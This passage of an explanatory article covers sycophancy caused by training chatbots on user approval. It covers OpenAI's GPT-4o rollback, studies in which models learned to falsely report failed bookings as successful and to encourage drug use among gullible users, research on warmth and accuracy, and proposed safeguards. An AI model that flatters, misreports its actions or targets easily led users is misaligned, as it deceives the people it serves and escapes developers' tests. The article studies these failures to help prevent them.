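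A made-up example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail when combined. A user plans to quit their job tomorrow to sell candles. A candid reply suggests selling a few first, and a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The main signal scores the candid reply 0.5 higher, and each of three changes adds 0.2 to the flattering reply's score. The candid reply still leads by 0.3 with any single change, but trails by 0.1 with all three. If the starting model wrote both replies equally often and τ, the strength of the drift penalty, is 0.1, the trained model writes the candid reply 95% of the time with one change and 27% with all three.

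Before the launch, OpenAI's offline test results generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about the change in tone, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched despite these concerns because the test results were favourable, and later called the decision wrong.

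The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback had made the problem clear, and that night OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs, much as Meta did with hearts, and that it proved too easy to over-optimise. This is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. Lambert also relays a suggestion from John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, that sycophancy probably results when the person who writes the prompt also judges the answer. The candle seller, unlike a hired rater, has a stake in hearing that the plan is brilliant.

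OpenAI promised several changes:

- to treat problems with behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good
- to give more weight to hands-on testing and add tests for sycophancy
- to let volunteers try some versions before release
- to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has since published some sycophancy results. The GPT-5 system card, quoted in the LessWrong post *GPT-5s Are Alive*, gives scores of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. In early live tests, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paid users. The offline score fell by 64%, so the two measurements roughly agree, although OpenAI defined and ran both. The post describes the improvement as welcome but raises the concern that training against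 obvious flattery will eventually produce flattery that users don't notice.

OpenAI had also admitted that its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of its launch process. In October 2025, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for emotional reliance. The company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of what it wanted. These figures describe GPT-5, which several newer models have since replaced.

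### Targeting the users who are easiest to please

Researchers had shown before the rollback that training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could produce much worse behaviour than flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small models, mainly Llama-3-8B, over several rounds. In each round, a language model played the user and rated each conversation, and the team trained the chatbot on these ratings.

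In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it tried to talk the user out of the trip instead, for example by mentioning the weather in New York. In another, users described a temptation such as drug use and rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them, so it learned to do that. These habits appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had behaved well in nearly all cases.

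Not everyone would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues also mixed two kinds of user. Some had a background that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The rest rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage them while giving the others sound advice.

Average ratings or a small random test can easily miss harmful behaviour that affects few users. If 2% of users get harmful advice, there is a 36% chance that a random sample of 50 conversations includes none of them. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training throughout had little effect on the harmful behaviour but improved safety test scores, which could give a developer false confidence. Using an LLM judge to remove problematic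 conversations from the training data worked somewhat better, but sometimes the model learned subtler manipulation instead.

This 2024 experiment used a small model, and the researchers planted the signs of gullibility themselves. Real signs would be less obvious, though newer models are also better at detecting them. The experiment shows that training on thumbs ratings can teach a model to target gullible users for manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in deployed chatbots.

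There is some evidence that real people don't notice manipulation either. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which GPT-4o advisers had a hidden objective. The odds that participants chose the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the advisers as helpful, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have seen nothing wrong. The objective came directly from the researchers, though, not from training on approval.

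### Does a warmer chatbot make more mistakes?

Meta's chatbot became warmer when trained on users' heart reactions, and warmth may make a model less accurate. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested this without user ratings. The researchers told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewrites.

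The warm models answered incorrectly 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, on average, when asked about general facts, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad. When the user suggested a wrong answer, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap was 11 points. The paper's summary gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

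The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the gap, and most of the models did about as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, which suggests that warmth caused the extra errors. Instructing models to be warm, instead of training them, had a smaller and less consistent effect.

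The study's 2025 preprint was called *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*. In the published title, the claim is only that warmth "can" have this effect, which fits the later evidence better.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the original study lacked a crucial comparison, with models trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They ran it with 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and three models with about 8 billion parameters. One further version used a tone suited to the subject. These are the average changes across the three models, in percentage points:

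| Test | Original tone | Warm | Tone suited to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts (TriviaQA) | −7.0 | −6.7 | −8.0 |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | −7.0 | −5.7 | −5.0 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | −5.0 | −5.3 | −4.3 |

Training on the original replies did as much damage as training on warm ones, so in this experiment most of the damage came from the conversations. The comparison is imperfect because a rewrite can change more than tone. If the model that rewrote the replies was better than the ChatGPT that wrote them, it may have improved them in other ways and hidden some of the damage warmth did. That could also explain why the cold models in the earlier study did so well.

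Shi and colleagues then trained the models on 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. Even with warm answers, the models' scores on the three tests in the table changed by at most three points. This suggests that developers can avoid much of the damage, though training on similar questions presumably helped.

However, their results also contain evidence against warmth. On a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, the three models trained on matched warm answers scored 9 to 23 points lower than before. When the answers used a suitable tone instead, two models lost 6 and 8 points and the third gained 20. This test had no version in the original tone, but warmth does seem to have made these models less honest. In a single preliminary run, the team also rewarded one small model directly for empathy, which is closer to training on approval. Its empathy rose,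 but its factual recall and honesty fell.

*Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) made four models warmer and safer, so warmth doesn't have to weaken safety. All four lost a little general knowledge. The study calls this consistent with Ibrahim and colleagues' findings, although most of Ibrahim's warm models kept their general knowledge. A developer shouldn't assume that a warmer model is less accurate, or that a change of tone won't affect accuracy.

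### Why users should still have a say

Developers would lose useful information if they went back to paid raters. Raters work to someone else's guidelines, and they don't know whether the candle seller has savings, or whether someone who asked for a short answer was satisfied with it. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. User feedback also helped reveal the sycophantic update within two days, after the company's own tests had missed it.

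Using paid raters doesn't avoid the problem either. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review, cites work by Sharma and colleagues, which found that in human preference data, answers that matched a user's stated view often got higher ratings. A rater has less at stake than the user but may still like agreement.

User reactions are probably most useful for finding problems and comparing versions. They can also be a reasonable reward for tone, where taste matters and there may be no fact to check, but they are a poor reward for advice that the user can only judge later.

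### Limiting the damage

The simplest remedy is to give approval less weight. Meta's moderate version avoided the repetitive goodbyes and lost less helpfulness than the aggressive version. But it still said "bye" nearly three times as often as the baseline, asked half as many follow-up questions, and had about as many safety violations as the aggressive version. The side effects didn't shrink in proportion to the weight. OpenAI found that a low weight can also fail in combination with other changes, so developers need to test the finished model as well as each change.

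Han and colleagues propose a helpfulness constraint, which they haven't tested. A predicted heart would add to an answer's reward only if the answer also scored high enough for helpfulness. Suppose the threshold is 1.0 and a user says hello. A premature goodbye that scores 0.4 for helpfulness would earn nothing for its predicted heart. At the end of a conversation, the same goodbye might score 1.2 and keep its reward.

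This is better than relying on one reward to offset another, but it depends on the helpfulness model. If raters reward cheerful answers, perhaps through a halo effect, a flattering answer can pass the threshold. Questions with definite answers need a separate fact check. For the candle seller, the developer could also require the answer to mention the main risk of quitting a job tomorrow.

Sycophancy tests before launch would have addressed the gap that OpenAI identified. A simple test asks the same questions in three ways:

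| What the user adds | Correct answers, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No opinion | 90 |
| A wrong answer | 70 |
| The right answer | 98 |

In this invented example, the chatbot loses 20 correct answers when users suggest wrong ones, which directly measures sycophancy about facts. The last row matters because a chatbot could avoid that loss by contradicting every user. Ibrahim and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the test with users who say they are sad, and Williams and colleagues' results are a reason to include users who seem easily led. Experts need to judge the answers to questions about life choices, and a bad result must be grounds for stopping the launch.

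Even a good test before launch can't show whether a chatbot's advice turns out well. Companies can track return visits, but people may return to a chatbot because it flatters them. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reports on a 2026 study in *Science* with 2,405 participants. People who got advice about a personal conflict from a sycophantic chatbot were less willing to apologise and more convinced that they were right. They also preferred it to candid chatbots, even when its advice was bad.

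Asking users later would catch some of this. The traveller going to Leeds might have given the chatbot a thumbs-up on Thursday, but on Monday they could say that the train never came. Someone whose booking had failed without their knowledge would also find out by the day of the flight. Asking later works less well for personal conflicts, because someone who wrongly refused to apologise may still think the advice was excellent. For these cases, a developer could run a study that also asks the other person, if both people consent.

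Such answers arrive too late and are too few to train on easily, and people often can't tie an outcome to one reply. The answers are more practical for comparing versions of a chatbot. If 80% of one version's users would say a week later that its advice worked out, and 82% of another's would, a developer needs about 6,000 responses for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could collect that many, but it would have to check that the people who reply aren't mainly those who liked the chatbot.
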